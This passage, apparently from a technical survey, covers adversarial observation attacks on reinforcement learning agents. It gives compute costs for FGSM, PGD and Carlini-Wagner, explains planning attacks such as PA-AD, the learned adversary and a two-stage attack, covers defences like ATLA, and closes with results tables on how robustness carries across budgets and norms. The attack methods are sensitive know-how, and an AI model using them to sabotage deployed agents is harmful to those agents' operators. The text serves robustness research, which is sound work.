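|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 81 seconds |
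| PGD | 50 | 68 minutes |
| PGD with ten restarts, run in sequence | 500 | 11 hours |
| Carlini-Wagner, five values of $c$ with 1,000 steps each | 5,000 | 4.7 days |

These are upper estimates for that card, because the researcher can run many episodes in parallel and compute their gradients in one batch. The researcher still has to process the frames within an episode in order, since each frame depends on the previous action.

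Even in 2017, the 3.1 million steps of the 50-step test would have taken very roughly 12 to 47 minutes, at the speed of the attacks that Kos, Fischer and Song ran on generative models that year. Running time therefore does not explain why the re-training experiment has no iterative attack.

Researchers have nevertheless continued to choose attacks that need less computation. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) uses FGSM rather than PGD or Carlini-Wagner for this reason. That can be a sensible choice for showing that an undefended agent is vulnerable, since one successful attack is enough, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a defended agent is robust.

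More attack steps don't always expose more weakness. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) reports that 50-step PGD did not reduce the rewards of robustly trained Atari agents any further. When a longer search changes nothing, the compute is better used for random restarts, larger steps or a different objective.

### Why single-step training is the usual choice

The attack's computation matters far more in training, where the attack runs on millions of observations. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per observation to update the weights. Training on FGSM adds one more pair, and training on $K$-step PGD adds $K$. With $K=10$, PGD training needs 11 pairs per observation, while FGSM training needs 2.

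If a DQN trains for six million frames and the trainer perturbs each frame once, at 1.3 ms per attack step, FGSM adds about 2.2 hours, ten-step PGD 22 hours, and fifty-step PGD four and a half days. Zhang and colleagues needed about 15 hours to train an ordinary DQN for that many frames, so on similar hardware FGSM would lengthen training by about 15%, and ten-step PGD would more than double it. This is a good reason to train on FGSM, but it shouldn't affect the choice of attack for the final test, which takes only minutes or hours.

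Pass counts overstate the difference in practice. *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020), a study of image classifiers, compared 20-step PGD training with FGSM training that adds a penalty on curvature. The FGSM method needs three pairs of passes per batch to prepare its perturbation and penalty, compared with 20 for PGD. It took half as long to train, though the pass counts alone would imply a fifth or a sixth. Both methods share some of the work in a training run, which for an agent includes running the environment.

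Some robust training methods save computation by not running an attack. RADIAL, for example, relies on its bounds instead. On the same hardware, a RADIAL-DQN took 17 hours to train, including its initial ordinary training, and an SA-DQN took 35 hours.

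## Attacks that plan over a whole episode

An attack on a single observation ignores the observations that follow, no matter how many PGD steps it uses. An attacker who plans ahead can first steer the agent into a state where its next mistake greatly reduces its return. Attacks that learn to do this have sharply lowered the returns of some agents that performed well under MAD and Robust Sarsa. Such attacks are difficult to learn, however, so a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the agent is robust.

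### A trap two steps away

Suppose an agent in state 1 should stay where it is, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. One wrong action, "slip", gives a reward of -1 and also ends the episode. Another, "detour", gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2. There the agent would normally turn back, again for a reward of 0, but the wrong action, "fall", gives a reward of -10. The attacker can induce any of these actions within the budget, and the discount factor is 0.99.

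| State | Action | Reward now | $Q^\pi$, if the agent then plays normally | Return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Slip | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | Detour | 0 | 0 | −9.9 |
| 2 | Turn back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Fall | −10 | −10 | −10 |

An attacker who picks the action with the lowest $Q^\pi$ in state 1 chooses "slip", and the agent loses 1 point. An attacker who plans ahead chooses "detour" and then "fall", for a discounted loss of 9.9. The $Q^\pi$ values are correct, but they measure the return when the agent plays normally after its first mistake, so a more accurate critic would not help. The preferred-action loss and MAD only push the agent away from "stay" and do not determine which wrong action replaces it.

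Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that all the common per-observation objectives have this problem. For each one, they constructed an environment in which an attacker can optimise the objective perfectly and still miss the most damaging attack.

Sometimes an attacker does best by leaving the observation unchanged. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a grid in which the routes to the best and worst outcomes share a cell, and both continue to the right from there. In that cell, an attack that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action steers it off the route to the worst outcome.

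### The attacker's decision process

A Markov decision process is a problem in which someone repeatedly observes a state, acts and receives a reward, and in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's own task has this form. If the agent's policy is fixed, so does the attacker's, because the policy is then just another part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's action is the perturbation $\eta$, the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the next state follows the probabilities

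$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\eta)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x+\eta)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

where $x$ is the clean observation in state $s$ and $p$ describes how the environment responds to the agent's actions. If the agent has a memory, its contents must count as part of the state.

Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest return to which any attacker within the budget can hold the agent from state $s$ onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

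$$V_{\min}(s)=\min_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid x+\eta)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\min}(s')\Big]$$

The bracket would be $Q^\pi(s,a)$ if it contained $V^\pi$. Using $V_{\min}$ instead takes account of all later attacks.

Write $\mathcal{T}U$ for the result of putting any function $U$ in place of $V_{\min}$ on the right-hand side. For a fixed perturbation, two functions $U$ and $W$ give results that differ only by $\gamma$ times a weighted average of $U-W$, and minimising over perturbations cannot widen the largest gap. Therefore

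$$\max_s\big|\mathcal{T}U(s)-\mathcal{T}W(s)\big|\ \le\ \gamma\,\max_s\big|U(s)-W(s)\big|$$

This contraction property guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution and that repeatedly applying $\mathcal{T}$ converges to it from any starting point. An attacker who picks the minimising perturbation in every state is then optimal whichever state the episode starts in. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 460 applications reduce the error by a factor of at least 100.

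Starting from $V^\pi$, the first round gives the attack that minimises the expected $Q^\pi$. In the example, all starting values are zero. The first round gives −1 for state 1 and −10 for state 2, so "slip" still looks best in state 1. The second round carries the −10 back to state 1, whose value becomes −9.9.

The 2020 study that introduced SA-DQN showed that an agent training under attack may have no single best policy. Attacking a fixed policy is an easier problem because an optimal attack always exists. Finding that attack exactly requires a calculation over every state, which is impossible for Atari or a simulated robot. The attacker therefore has to learn an approximation, and the agent's true worst-case return may be lower than its return under the learned attack.

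Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, computed the optimal attack exactly for a small grid. Their agent used a table of values instead of a neural network, and it reached its target easily without an attack. The attacker could show the agent a neighbouring cell in place of its own, and the optimal attack repeatedly sent it into a trap. A smoother network would not fix this weakness, because the agent's policy goes wrong whenever it mistakes one cell for the next.

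### Learning the attack by trial and error

For larger environments, Zhang and colleagues trained a second neural network to attack the agent. The network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the attacker clips to the budget and adds to the agent's observation. They trained the network with PPO, using the negative of the agent's reward as its reward. The attacker doesn't need the policy's weights, but must be able to run the agent for many episodes and see its rewards.

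On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an ordinary PPO agent averaged a reward of 5,687 without an attack. Robust Sarsa reduced this to 268, and the robot more or less stopped. The learned adversary reduced it to −872 at the same budget by making the robot walk backwards.

The attacking network has to choose a change for every input value, however, and many Atari agents have tens of thousands of them. Sun and colleagues avoided this with an attack called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which divides the work. A network called the *director* learns by reinforcement learning which action the agent should take, and an optimiser called the *actor* computes a perturbation to produce it. The director needs to choose among at most 18 Atari actions. If the agent always takes its highest-scoring action and the director asks for $\hat a$, the actor solves

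$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(\pi(\hat a\mid x+\eta)-\max_{a\ne\hat a}\pi(a\mid x+\eta)\Big)$$

This is an ordinary targeted attack, which FGSM or PGD can carry out. In the example, the director would learn to choose "detour" in state 1 and "fall" in state 2. For a robot with continuous actions, the director chooses a target action and the actor brings the policy's output as close to it as the budget allows.

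If the agent samples its actions, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as possible that way. In principle, always shifting them as far as possible does not weaken the attack. As the action probabilities in one state move along a straight line, the agent's expected return never switches between rising and falling, so one end of the line is at least as harmful as any point between.

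Sun and colleagues proved that an optimal director combined with an exact actor produces an optimal attack. Neither condition holds in practice, because the director is a neural network with limited training and the actor uses FGSM or PGD, which may miss the required perturbation. For agents that sample their actions, the actor also uses a simplified objective. Unlike the learned adversary, PA-AD requires the policy's weights.

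### Results against hardened agents

The strongest test uses SA-PPO agents, which had already withstood per-observation attacks. Their training penalized how far a perturbation could move their actions. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, with results for the first four conditions from Zhang and colleagues and those for PA-AD from Sun and colleagues. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner.

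| SA-PPO agent | ε | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

The Walker2d agent kept more than 80% of its return under MAD and Robust Sarsa, 65% under the learned adversary and 23% under PA-AD. The Ant agent kept 79% under Robust Sarsa, but its return fell below zero under PA-AD. On Hopper, Robust Sarsa already caused most of the loss in return, so planning added little. The HalfCheetah agent kept 69% even under PA-AD, although its clean return was about half that of an ordinary agent.

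Some of PA-AD's advantage may come from trying more candidates. Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD adversaries and reported the most harmful one, whereas their Robust Sarsa results came from the best of 30 critics.

Their Atari tests give a cleaner comparison because every attack on the hardened agents used 30 PGD steps, each a tenth of the budget, and only the objective differed. Together, the steps were large enough to cross the permitted range. RADIAL-DQN scored 39,102 in RoadRunner without an attack. At a budget of 3/255, PGD on the preferred-action loss reduced this to 9,808 and PA-AD reduced it to 1,366. Random noise reduced it to 23,766, but a critic-guided attack left it at 39,866. The A3C version of RADIAL still scored 29,768 under PA-AD at the same budget, compared with 30,854 without an attack.

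PA-AD also had little success against SA-DQN at 1/255. In RoadRunner, the score was 38,652 under PA-AD and 40,422 under PGD on the preferred-action loss, a difference of about one standard error. In BankHeist, the score stayed at 1,237. This is unsurprising because nearly all of this agent's actions have certificates, which an attack cannot overcome by planning.

Sun and colleagues also attacked a BankHeist agent that had been trained with A2C while under the preferred-action attack, a setup close to Kos and Song's in Pong. Sun and colleagues computed that attack with FGSM in most of their experiments, but they do not say how they computed it when training this agent.

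| BankHeist agent | No attack | ε | Preferred-action attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A2C | 1,228 | 1/255 | 972 | 436 |
| Ordinary A2C | 1,228 | 3/255 | 697 | 284 |
| A2C trained under attack | 948 | 1/255 | 927 | 704 |
| A2C trained under attack | 948 | 3/255 | 813 | 521 |

At 1/255, the agent trained under attack lost 2% of its score to the kind of attack it had trained on and 26% to PA-AD. The ordinary agent lost 64% to PA-AD, so the training helped, but it also lowered the clean score by almost a quarter.

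### When the learner fails

Although the learned adversary is optimal in theory, it can do less harm in practice than a simple attack. Sun and colleagues trained it against ordinary DQN agents in seven Atari games, for as many steps as PA-AD, and it was hardly more harmful than random noise in any of them. In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 (about a twentieth of a brightness level), the agent scored 20 under the learned adversary, −10 under FGSM and −21 under PA-AD.

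The learned adversary can also be weaker than PA-AD when inputs are small. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, the agent observes only two numbers. The learned adversary lowered a DQN's return to −128, while PA-AD lowered it to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200. Rewards in this task give little feedback on whether an attack is improving, so a learner that tries perturbations largely at random may rarely find one that works.

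The outcome also depends heavily on the training settings. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for each method on Walker2d. Only one learned adversary brought the average return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the clean return. About a fifth of the PA-AD adversaries brought it below 2,000. A single trained adversary that has no effect is therefore very weak evidence that the agent is robust. At the reported average of 1.92 hours per learned adversary, 216 runs would take about 17 days on one graphics card.

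### Learning a harmful policy first

Qiaoben and colleagues separated the planning from the attack altogether. In the first stage, the attacker plays the game without perturbations and trains a policy $\pi^-$ to earn as *little* reward as possible. In the second stage, the attacker perturbs each of the agent's observations so that the agent imitates this harmful policy:

$$\min_{\eta}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x+\eta)\,\|\,\pi^-(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

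PGD can carry out the minimisation over perturbations within the budget. The harmful policy depends only on the game, so an attacker could reuse it against different agents. Training this policy on Atari took one million steps, compared with 10 to 40 million for the agents under attack.

In the two-state example, $\pi^-$ chooses "detour" and then "fall", as the optimal attacker does. The method can go wrong because its first stage ignores the perturbation budget. If no permitted perturbation can make the agent fall in state 2, the attack still sends it on the detour and gains nothing, when "slip" would have lowered its reward by a point. The optimal attack avoids this mistake because its Bellman equation includes only perturbations within the budget. Qiaoben and colleagues' theoretical advantage also holds only if the perturbed agent follows the harmful policy closely enough.

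They compared the methods on ordinary PPO agents, with these average returns over 50 episodes:

| Task | ε | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,861 | 413 | −493 | −841 |
| Hopper | 0.07 | 3,290 | 2,808 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 4,491 | 1,299 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,102 | 339 | −658 | −315 |

The two-stage attack did more harm on three of the four tasks. No attack can do more harm than an optimal adversary, so the learned adversaries on those tasks cannot have been optimal. The Walker2d result also suggests that the learned adversary was poorly trained. Sun and colleagues' PA-AD lowered the return of what appears to be the same agent to 804 with a third of this budget, and a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a well-trained adversary should have lowered it at least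 as far. On Ant, Zhang and colleagues had reached −872 with their learned adversary at the same budget, so the two-stage attack's advantage there may only reflect a weaker reproduction of that adversary.

The Atari results show more clearly how much the harmful policy contributes, because several attack objectives used the same ten steps of PGD. In Space Invaders, a DQN agent scored 96 under the critic attack, 172 under the preferred-action attack and 0 under the two-stage attack. In BeamRider the scores were 150, 211 and 7. More steps did not always make the attack stronger. In Qbert, an A2C agent scored 47 under the two-stage attack with single-step FGSM and 301 with PGD. Each score is an average over only five episodes. Qiaoben and colleagues did not run the learned adversary on Atari. None of their agents had received robust training, so it remains unknown how the two-stage attack performs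 against agents that have.

### Training against a planning attacker

Agents can also be trained against a learned adversary. Zhang and colleagues' method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), alternates between training the adversary with the agent frozen and training the agent with the adversary frozen. They also gave some agents a recurrent memory, because under a fixed attacker a single observation no longer reveals the true state, but earlier observations can help the agent infer it. On the small grid, a policy with a memory of only eight states almost eliminated the effect of the optimal attack.

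Alternating training alone was not enough. On Ant, under the most harmful of six attacks, an ATLA agent without memory had an average return of 33, and one with memory had 716. Adding the smoothness penalty to the agent with memory raised its average to 3,765, compared with 2,511 for SA-PPO, which used the penalty without alternating training. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory outperformed SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their published results SA-PPO had the higher return under attack on both, with 1,076 against 976 on Hopper and 2,908 against 2,213 on Walker2d.

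Sun and colleagues then attacked the strongest ATLA agents, which had both memory and the penalty. They also trained their own agents, called PA-ATLA, by the same alternating method, with PA-AD as the adversary.

| Task | Agent | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
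| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The ATLA agent on Ant kept 70% of its return under the kind of learned adversary it had trained with, but 4% under PA-AD. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the learned adversary did less harm to the ATLA agents than Robust Sarsa, which doesn't plan. Against the PA-ATLA agent on Hopper, the learned adversary did much more harm than PA-AD. None of these experiments can therefore establish robustness to the optimal adversary, and a robustness claim should name the attacks used to test it.

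*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a 2024 attack that exploits correlations between observations over time to lower the returns of robust policies further.

Alternating training also needs twice as many interactions with the environment, because the agent and the adversary each need their own. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) identifies this problem and proposes a method that avoids the second set. Schott and colleagues warn that training against too strong an attack can leave the agent with nothing to learn from, because the effects of perturbations build up over an episode and can make the task practically unsolvable.

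## How far robustness to one attack carries over to others

If no perturbation in a set can harm an agent, every attack confined to that set fails, however long it searches and however far ahead it plans. Resistance to one particular attack gives no such assurance, because that attack may have missed the harmful perturbations. Write $R(A)$ for the agent's return under an attack $A$, and $W(S)$ for the lowest return that any attack can cause with perturbations from a set $S$. If $A$ uses only perturbations from $S$, and a larger set $S'$ contains all of $S$, then

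$$R(A)\ \ge\ W(S)\ \ge\ W(S')$$

A test measures $R(A)$, which is only an upper limit on $W(S)$. A certificate gives a lower limit on $W(S)$, but none on $W(S')$.

Robustness to one attack can fail to carry over to another in four ways. A stronger search can find a harmful perturbation that a weaker one missed in the same set of allowed perturbations. A larger budget adds perturbations to that set. A different norm changes the set's shape, allowing some perturbations that the old norm excluded. Some changes, such as erasing a pedestrian from a camera picture, fall outside any norm limit that researchers normally use.

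### One frame under two norms

Kos and Song's agent saw 42×42 frames, and the larger of their two FGSM budgets in re-training was an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.005. Changing all 1,764 pixels by 0.005 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.005 × 42, or 0.21. An $\ell_2$ limit of 0.21 therefore allows everything that the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows, but it also allows a single pixel to change by 0.21, which is 42 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. A guarantee for the $\ell_\infty$ limit covers all $\ell_2$ perturbations only up to a length of 0.005, because a longer one could change a single pixel by more than 0.005.

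How much this matters depends on how many pixels the policy relies on. An attacker can shift a linear score with weights $w$ by $0.005\,\|w\|_1$ under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and by $0.21\,\|w\|_2$ under the $\ell_2$ limit. The two shifts are equal if 1,764 pixels make up the whole input and their weights are equal in size. If only 100 pixels matter, and they matter equally, the $\ell_2$ attacker can shift the score 4.2 times as far. Training under an $\ell_\infty$ limit penalises $\|w\|_1$, which favours weights concentrated on a few pixels, and an $\ell_2$ attacker does best against such weights.

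An $\ell_2$ limit of 0.21 may be enough to hide the ball. The ball is two pixels wide and four high in the original game, so it shrinks to roughly half a pixel at 42×42. By a rough estimate, erasing it takes an $\ell_2$ change of between 0.16 and 0.32, depending on how the scaling spreads the ball over neighbouring pixels. Re-training cannot teach an agent to see a ball that is missing from its observation, although a memory of earlier frames might help.

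### Wang's training against stronger searches

Training on an iterative attack can protect an agent from other iterative attacks in the same set. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained PPO agents to solve

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\|\eta_t\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t+\eta_t)$$

The inner minimum covers whole episodes and is too expensive to compute, so Wang replaced it with an attack on one frame at a time. Ideally, this attack would minimise the expected value $\sum_a\pi(a\mid x+\eta)\,Q(s,a)$, but PPO doesn't learn $Q$. Suppose, however, that the policy is a softmax of the $Q$ values, so that $\log\pi(a\mid x)=Q(s,a)/T-c$, where $T$ and $c$ don't depend on the action. Then

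$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid x+\eta)\log\pi(a\mid x)=\frac1T\sum_a\pi(a\mid x+\eta)\,Q(s,a)-c$$

The attacker can therefore minimise the left-hand side, which requires only the policy to compute. The softmax relation holds for the best policy with a given amount of randomness, so it is only approximate early in training.

The training method, ATPA, runs this attack on every frame. The attack starts from a random point and takes seven PGD steps of two brightness levels each, which together are enough to cross the permitted range of four levels out of 255 in either direction. Wang compared ATPA with a stage-wise version of Kos and Song's method, which trains the agent normally for the first third of the run and then perturbs every frame. The stage-wise agents seem to have trained on the same seven-step PGD attack, so their results do not show what re-training on FGSM achieves.

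The three test attacks were Wang's own attack, PGD on the preferred-action loss, and PGD towards the worst action. The table gives the lowest of the three returns. Each figure is an average over 2,500 episodes from five separately trained agents.

| Game | Training | No attack | Random noise | Most harmful PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Ordinary | 99.4 | 98.7 | −8.9 |
| Boxing | Stage-wise | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
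| Boxing | ATPA | 98.2 | 98.3 | 97.6 |
| Space Invaders | Ordinary | 2,836 | 2,846 | 63 |
| Space Invaders | Stage-wise | 2,408 | 2,445 | 1,975 |
| Space Invaders | ATPA | 2,719 | 2,728 | 2,558 |
| Carnival | Ordinary | 4,387 | 4,389 | 524 |
| Carnival | Stage-wise | 3,918 | 3,919 | 3,743 |
| Carnival | ATPA | 4,586 | 4,585 | 4,506 |

These agents did far better than Zhang and colleagues' DQNs, which were attacked during half of their training frames and still lost nearly all their reward under PGD. One likely reason is that PPO learns only from recent experience, so the perturbations it trains on still match the current policy. Wang's agents also trained for 100 million steps, while the DQNs trained for six million frames.

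The test attacks differed in their objectives but shared the training attack's budget and number of steps. Wang also varied the starting point, running the search from 50 random points for each of 50,000 states and comparing the resulting action distributions. Large differences were rare once ATPA had converged, so restarts probably would not have found much worse perturbations. A longer search or an attacker who plans ahead might still have found them.

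### Larger budgets

Tekgul and Marchal trained SA-DQN agents with a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004, and tested them at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, roughly 2.5, 5 and 13 times as large. They used FGSM, a universal pattern built with DeepFool, and a pattern computed from averaged gradients either at the start of each episode or in advance. They also ran a version of the DeepFool pattern that repeats across stacked frames, but these agents see only one frame at a time, so the two versions are identical. Each figure is an average over ten episodes.

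| Game | ε | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool pattern | Averaged gradients, each episode | Averaged gradients, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 21.0 | −14.6 | −20.6 | −20.5 | −21.0 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Freeway | 0.02 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
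| Freeway | 0.05 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 21.1 |

In Pong, protection extended to attacks larger than the training budget, but collapsed between budgets of 0.01 and 0.02. The defended agent held up far better in Freeway, though the game may explain part of this. The player moves a chicken across a road, and an agent that always moves up scores about 21 without looking at the cars. At the largest budget, the defended agent scored near 21, so it may have been doing little more than moving up. The undefended agent, by contrast, stopped crossing the road almost entirely.

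At a budget of 0.02 in Pong, the fixed patterns did more harm than FGSM. This suggests some gradient masking, but the agent's score under FGSM varied so much between episodes that it differs from the score under the DeepFool pattern by only about two standard errors. Tekgul and Marchal did not run per-frame PGD or Carlini-Wagner, so the agent's perfect scores at 0.01 may not be its worst case. Results can differ greatly between attacks, as with the RADIAL agent that withstood FGSM but lost almost every point under PGD.

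Resistance to one method at a large budget does not guarantee resistance to another at a small one. Tekgul and Marchal also tested Visual Foresight, a defence that predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. If the $Q$ estimates for the predicted and observed frames differ enough, the agent acts on the predicted frame. In Pong, an agent with this defence kept its 21 points under FGSM at 0.05, but averaged 0.7 under the DeepFool pattern and −21.0 under the prepared averaged-gradient pattern at 0.01. A fixed pattern also appears in the earlier frames, so the predicted frame may contain it too.

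### Training across budgets

Kos and Song found that re-training at one FGSM magnitude also helped at others, but Schott and colleagues found less carryover in January 2026 experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot. They fine-tuned a pre-trained agent under a one-step $\ell_2$ attack that follows the critic's gradient through the policy. Agents trained at one fixed magnitude did well at that magnitude but much less well at significantly smaller or larger ones. Drawing the magnitude at random during training protected agents over a wider range of magnitudes.

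Their own method, reward-preserving training, adapts the magnitude to the situation. They illustrate the reason with a narrow bridge. If the agent has to cross the bridge, a strong perturbation there makes the task impossible and teaches it nothing, while the same perturbation on open ground would be useful practice. The attacker therefore has to leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the attainable return within reach:

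$$Q^{\text{attacked}}\ \ge\ Q^{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,\big(Q^{\text{clean}}-Q^{\text{worst}}\big)$$

Each $Q$ here is the best return an agent could obtain under an attack it has adapted to. If that return is 10 without an attack and 0 under the worst attack, $\alpha=0.6$ means that a return of at least 6 must remain attainable.

Nobody can compute these optimal values for a neural network, so the trainer estimates them for a slowly updated copy of the current policy. A single critic learns to predict the return from the state and the perturbation's magnitude. At each step the trainer checks 40 candidate magnitudes, finds the largest that satisfies the condition, and draws the actual magnitude from an exponential distribution whose samples mostly fall below it. Occasional stronger perturbations keep the critic's estimates reliable across the whole range.

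The agent with $\alpha=0.6$ had higher returns than the fixed-magnitude and random-magnitude agents at every attack magnitude tested, and also without an attack. The main comparison covers one task and three training runs per setting, and the paper is labeled preliminary. Training and testing used the same kind of attack, so the results are evidence of robustness across magnitudes, but not across norms or against longer searches.

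### Why protection in one norm can exclude another

For some pairs of attacks, no single policy can withstand both, even though separate policies could withstand each one. Suppose the correct action for a 42×42 frame is either "up" or "down". One pixel is 0.05 brighter than mid-grey when the correct action is "up" and 0.05 darker when it is "down". The other 1,763 pixels shift in the same direction, but by only 0.0025 each.

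An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.005 can reverse every faint pixel but not the clear one, so a policy that uses only the clear pixel is safe from it. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reverse the clear pixel, but reversing all the faint ones would take a perturbation of length 0.21, so a policy that adds up the faint pixels is safe from this attacker. No policy is safe from both, because an "up" frame with its faint pixels reversed is identical to a "down" frame with its clear pixel reversed, and any action the policy takes on that picture is wrong in one of the two cases.

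Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved in 2019 that a trade-off between robustness to different types of attack must exist in a simple statistical model of classification. Real images may not fit this model, so experiments are needed to measure how much the trade-off matters in practice.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, ran such experiments on MNIST, a set of 28×28 images of handwritten digits. They limited changes to 0.3 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 4.0 in the $\ell_2$ norm. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids. Changing every pixel by 0.3 is within the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but the change has an $\ell_2$ norm of 8.4, more than twice the $\ell_2$ limit. Turning 16 pixels from black to white is within the $\ell_2$ limit, but it changes each of those pixels by 1, which exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

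Besides PGD, they used what they call a second-order attack. Adversarial training can flatten the loss around an image, which leaves PGD with almost no gradient to follow. Their attack averages the gradient over random points nearby and takes a step of fixed length in that direction:

$$g=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[\nabla_x J(x+d)\big],\qquad x\leftarrow\Pi\Big(x+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big)$$

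where $\Pi$ returns the result to the permitted set and $\alpha$ is again a step size. The table shows accuracy for some of their networks.

| Training | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | Second-order, $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, $\ell_2$ | Second-order, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 92.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 0.4% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| PGD, alternating norms | 82.2% | 84.2% | 73.2% | 18.3% |
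| TRADES, alternating norms | 15.3% | 14.5% | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| Ensemble training, $\ell_\infty$ | 90.2% | 88.9% | 65.3% | 65.8% |

A weak attack made the network trained under the $\ell_\infty$ limit seem robust in the other norm too, but a stronger search reduced its accuracy there from 92.8% to zero. Part of the difference between the two attacks may come from step length, because the paper's PGD formula uses the raw gradient, so its steps shrink where the loss is flat.

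Alternating between norms during training helped only partly, and different training methods worked better against different norms. Ensemble training, which adds perturbations computed on other networks, gave the best balance of the five rows. Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10's colour images, so the collapse to zero may be specific to simple images like MNIST digits.

### How training moves an agent's sensitivities

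In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz looked for signs of a similar narrowing in Atari agents by running the Carlini-Wagner attack on ordinary agents and on SA-DDQN agents, the double-DQN form of SA-DQN. She kept perturbations that changed the agent's preferred action while changing every pixel by less than 1/255. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations for SA-DDQN agents had more of their energy at low spatial frequencies, meaning gradual changes of brightness across the picture, than those for ordinary agents, which had more fine-grained detail.

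The paper concludes that the attack overcomes a certified defence, but no attack within the budget can change a certified action. The attack must therefore have changed actions only on frames without a certificate, and both versions of SA-DQN had many such frames in RoadRunner. The paper does not report which version was attacked, how often the attack succeeded, or how much return the agents lost. Its results show that some perturbations within the training budget can still change the agent's action, but not that they ruin its play.

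In her second experiment, Korkmaz made changes far outside that budget, setting one pixel at a time to zero and measuring how much the resulting action lowered the agent's $Q$ estimate. To summarise how widely sensitivity was spread across pixels, she divided the $\ell_1$ norm of these measurements by their $\ell_2$ norm. If $n$ pixels have equal effects and the rest have none, this ratio is $\sqrt n$, so its square gives an effective number of sensitive pixels. Adversarial training reduced this effective number from about 2,480 to 4 in Pong, from 1,475 to 24 in BankHeist, from 2,890 to 420 in Freeway, and from 1,100 to 130 in RoadRunner.

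Given the linear calculation, this concentration is expected from training under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The ratio measures the spread of the effects and not their size, so it does not show that the agents became more vulnerable overall. Some sensitivities also changed location. In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was sensitive to several rows of pixels in a part of the screen it can never visit, while the adversarially trained agent was sensitive to a column elsewhere. In BankHeist, both agents were sensitive to pixels around the fuel gauge.

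### Changes to what the picture shows

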